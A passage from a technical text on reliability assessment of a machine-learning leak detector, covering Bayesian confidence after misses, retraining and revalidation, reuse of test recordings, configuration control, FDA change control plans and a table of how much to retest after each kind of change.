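A single miss can add more trials than the records saved. With testing alone, the engineers would need 4,742 trials in total to support the same claim if one of them was a miss. With *θ* = 0.9, the formula for clean trials no longer applies after a miss, and the assessor has to state the lowest miss rate the detector could have. If that rate is one in a million, the total rises from 755 trials to about 7,660.

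This happens even though the assessor with *θ* = 0.9 started with a better opinion of the detector, because under the least favourable prior a good detector now misses only one burst in a million. A miss from such a detector would be very unlikely, so a miss is strong evidence that the detector is bad. If the assessor can't rule out a detector that never fails, a miss reduces confidence to zero and no further testing restores it.

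The plant should also record whether each failure was a missed burst or a false alarm. Salako and Muhammad studied a safety monitor in a self-driving car that can fail in either way. In one case, an assessor who knew the type of failure needed about a thousand times as many further successes to regain confidence as one who knew only that something had failed. The second assessor's calculation was meant to be conservative, but it was far too optimistic because it left out the type of failure.

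### Where the starting confidence comes from

The main objection is that there is no agreed way to obtain *θ* for a learned model. The saving in the table comes entirely from *θ*, so overestimating it makes the saving illusory. If the plant assumes 0.9 and stops after 755 clean trials, but its evidence justified only 0.5, its confidence in the claim should be 68%, not 95%. If it assumed 0.95, it wouldn't test at all.

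A supplier's track record could be an objective source of evidence, but it is hard to establish. If all *n* of a developer's earlier products have succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that the next one will succeed as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 0.9 after eight successes. Success here means missing at most one burst in 100,000, and showing that for a single detector by testing alone takes 299,572 clean trials. Testing eight detectors would take about 2.4 million trials and save 2,240 on the ninth. Long service at other plants might provide this evidence instead, if somebody noticed and recorded every failure. Even then, the ninth detector has to be similar to the others, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure the similarity of two programs. Measuring it is probably no easier for two neural networks trained on different images.

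Zhao and colleagues expect much of the confidence in a self-driving car to come from simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. This is a more promising source of confidence, but it has little to do with training records. At the plant, confidence could similarly come from a conventional pressure switch that closes the valve if the detector doesn't. The claim would then be about the detector and the switch together.

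Expert judgement is the remaining option. Salako and Muhammad recommend eliciting it with formal methods, so that others can inspect the reasoning, but accept that the evidence need not point to one correct value. Assessments made before operation can also go badly wrong, and Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples. An assessor also cannot simply calculate *θ* from measurements of the development process. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a document on software reliability that gives no guidance on such calculations because the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence.

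It is easier to estimate how much the records contribute than to estimate *θ* as a whole. In the earlier weld-model example, a clean record raised the chance that a model was safe from 90% to about 92%, and a bad one lowered it to 60%. If the same figures hold for the detector, a clean record cuts the number of trials needed from 755 to 447, saving 31 days of testing, and a bad one raises it to 2,564, adding 181 days. These figures still depend on the initial 90%, which somebody has to justify.

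A plant can handle this uncertainty by calculating the number of trials for each value of *θ* its experts can defend and planning for the lowest *θ*. If they disagree about whether *θ* is 0.5 or 0.9, the plant should plan for 2,973 trials and use the supplier's records mainly as a guide to which bursts to stage.

### What retraining does to old results

Suppose the detector has passed its tests, and the supplier then adds 500 images of bursts hidden by steam and retrains it. With conventional software, engineers would work out which functions the change could affect and retest those. They can't narrow down the effects of retraining this way, so the clean trials apply only to a model that the plant no longer uses.

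Adelard concludes that any change to the inputs of training, even to the order of the data, is likely to require complete revalidation, meaning a new demonstration that the whole model is fit for its use. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argued in 1993 that a bad correction to ordinary software could do unlimited harm, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a correction was to run the program for a long time afterwards without seeing a failure caused by the correction.

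Discarding every old result may still be wasteful if there is good reason to think the new version is at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by adding a second number, *φ*, for the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. The first column of results below is theirs, for a car that has already driven 69 million miles without a fatality. The second comes from applying their formula to the leak detector after 755 clean trials.

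| Confidence *φ* that the new version is no worse | Further miles for the car | Further trials for the detector |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | 206 |
| 80% | 170 million | 1,929 |

With 80% confidence that the new detector is no worse than the old one, the plant needs to run more than the 755 trials it needed the first time. This is because the first assessment started with 90% confidence in the detector itself, whereas even perfect results from the old detector can't remove the 20% doubt about whether the new one is as good. If the plant could justify 90% confidence in the new detector directly, it would do better to start the assessment again.

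So the old trials are valuable only if *φ* is close to 100%. It is seldom justified to assume a value that high for a retrained model, since even two training runs on the same data can give different results.

Old evidence can lose much of its value even when the software hasn't changed. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions in the same city. It criticises the common practice of either counting all the old evidence or discarding it. In its example, if we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure replace about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software changes for later work.

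If the engineers recorded the camera images from every staged burst, they can test a new version of the leak detector on those recordings in minutes, because the detector's score doesn't affect the images that come before the alert. This doesn't work for an AI that controls a process. When a safety monitor makes a car brake, for instance, nobody can observe what would have happened if it hadn't braked. Salako and Muhammad explain that testers then have to reconstruct the alternative, and that the result depends on how they model it.

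Reusing the same recordings to test many versions, however, makes a pass weaker evidence. A detector that misses one burst in 1,000 has a 5% chance of passing a test of 2,995 bursts. If the supplier submits 20 retrained versions with that same miss rate, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. The plant should therefore stage some new bursts for each serious candidate.

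### Keeping track of versions

These calculations are possible only if plant staff know which version each result belongs to. This is another reason for configuration control, which Adelard thinks need not differ much from the usual practice for computer-based systems. Staff have to track the model and everything that went into it. They also have to watch for changes in the plant's equipment and surroundings, which can make the old training and test data unsuitable even if the model stays the same.

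Adelard wants operators to consider the cost of this before they build the system, because it may be affordable only where they expect very few changes. If the supplier retrains the detector every three months and each version needs 76 days of staged bursts, the rig will be in use 304 days a year.

### Changes agreed in advance

Medical device makers face the same problem. A significant change to an authorised device normally requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, the law has explicitly allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the risks. The maker can then make those changes without applying again, as long as it follows the plan.

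An early example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 with a plan for later modifications.

This is compatible with Adelard's advice, though it seems more relaxed. Under a change control plan, the maker still has to test a retrained model, because it may not behave like the old one. The plan settles in advance which tests the model must pass, so the regulator doesn't have to review every version. Fixing the tests and the pass mark beforehand also prevents the maker from choosing whichever test shows the new version at its best.

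A plan for the leak detector might let the supplier retrain it on new images from the same forty cameras, but not change the cameras or the type of model. Each version would have to detect every recorded burst and a new set of staged bursts. The supplier would report every version it tried, including those that failed, and the plant would keep the old version in case the new one performed badly. The difficult part is deciding how many new staged bursts to require, because that again depends on *θ* or *φ*.

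### How much to retest after each kind of change

A test result supports a particular claim about a particular model under particular operating conditions. Engineers can decide how much to retest by working out which of these a change affects. The table is a suggestion based on that idea and does not come from Adelard or the FDA.

| Activity | Change | What it affects | Retesting |
|---|---|---|---|
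| Data | Add, remove, relabel or reorder training images, then retrain | The whole model | Everything |
| Data | Revise a procedure that an assistant looks up | Answers that draw on the procedure | Questions that could lead to it, and a sample of others |
| Training | Change the loss, the settings or the random starting point | The whole model | Everything |
| Compute provision | Replace a server with an identical one | Nothing, if the set-up is correct | Rerun stored images and compare the scores |
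| Compute provision | Install a new type of processor or new software | Rounding, and possibly more | Compare scores on a large set, and retest everything if alerts change |
| Compute provision | Store the weights with fewer bits | The whole model | Everything |
| AI design strategy | Move the alert threshold | Alerts, but not scores | Recalculate the results from stored scores, and check the operators' workload |
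| AI design strategy | Install a different type of camera | The operating conditions | Everything, using images from the new cameras |
| AI design strategy | Remove another safeguard | The claim that the model has to support | The hazard analysis, then enough extra trials for the stricter claim |

Most changes to data and training call for a full retest because they produce new weights, and nobody can predict which scores will change. Revising the assistant's procedure is an exception because the weights stay the same. The engineers still need to try some unrelated questions, in case the assistant now retrieves the revised procedure when it should retrieve a different one.

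Engineers can check many changes to compute by comparing the new set-up directly with the old one. For the weld model, they could score 2,995 radiographs on both servers. If every verdict matches, they can be 95% confident that the new server changes fewer than one verdict in 1,000. This takes much less work than a full test because nobody has to know which welds are really cracked. But if only one weld in 1,000 is cracked, a server that changes one verdict in 1,000 could be changing the verdict on every crack. The set therefore needs plenty of radiographs of known cracks, and the engineers should count those separately.

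Changes to the design are the easiest to overlook, because the model may stay the same. Suppose the drain gauge also closes the valve and catches nine in ten of the bursts that the detector misses. If the detector misses one burst in 1,000, the two together miss one in 10,000. If the plant then removes the gauge to save on maintenance, the unchanged detector must miss no more than one in 10,000 by itself to keep the same overall rate. Showing this by testing alone takes 29,956 clean trials instead of 2,995.
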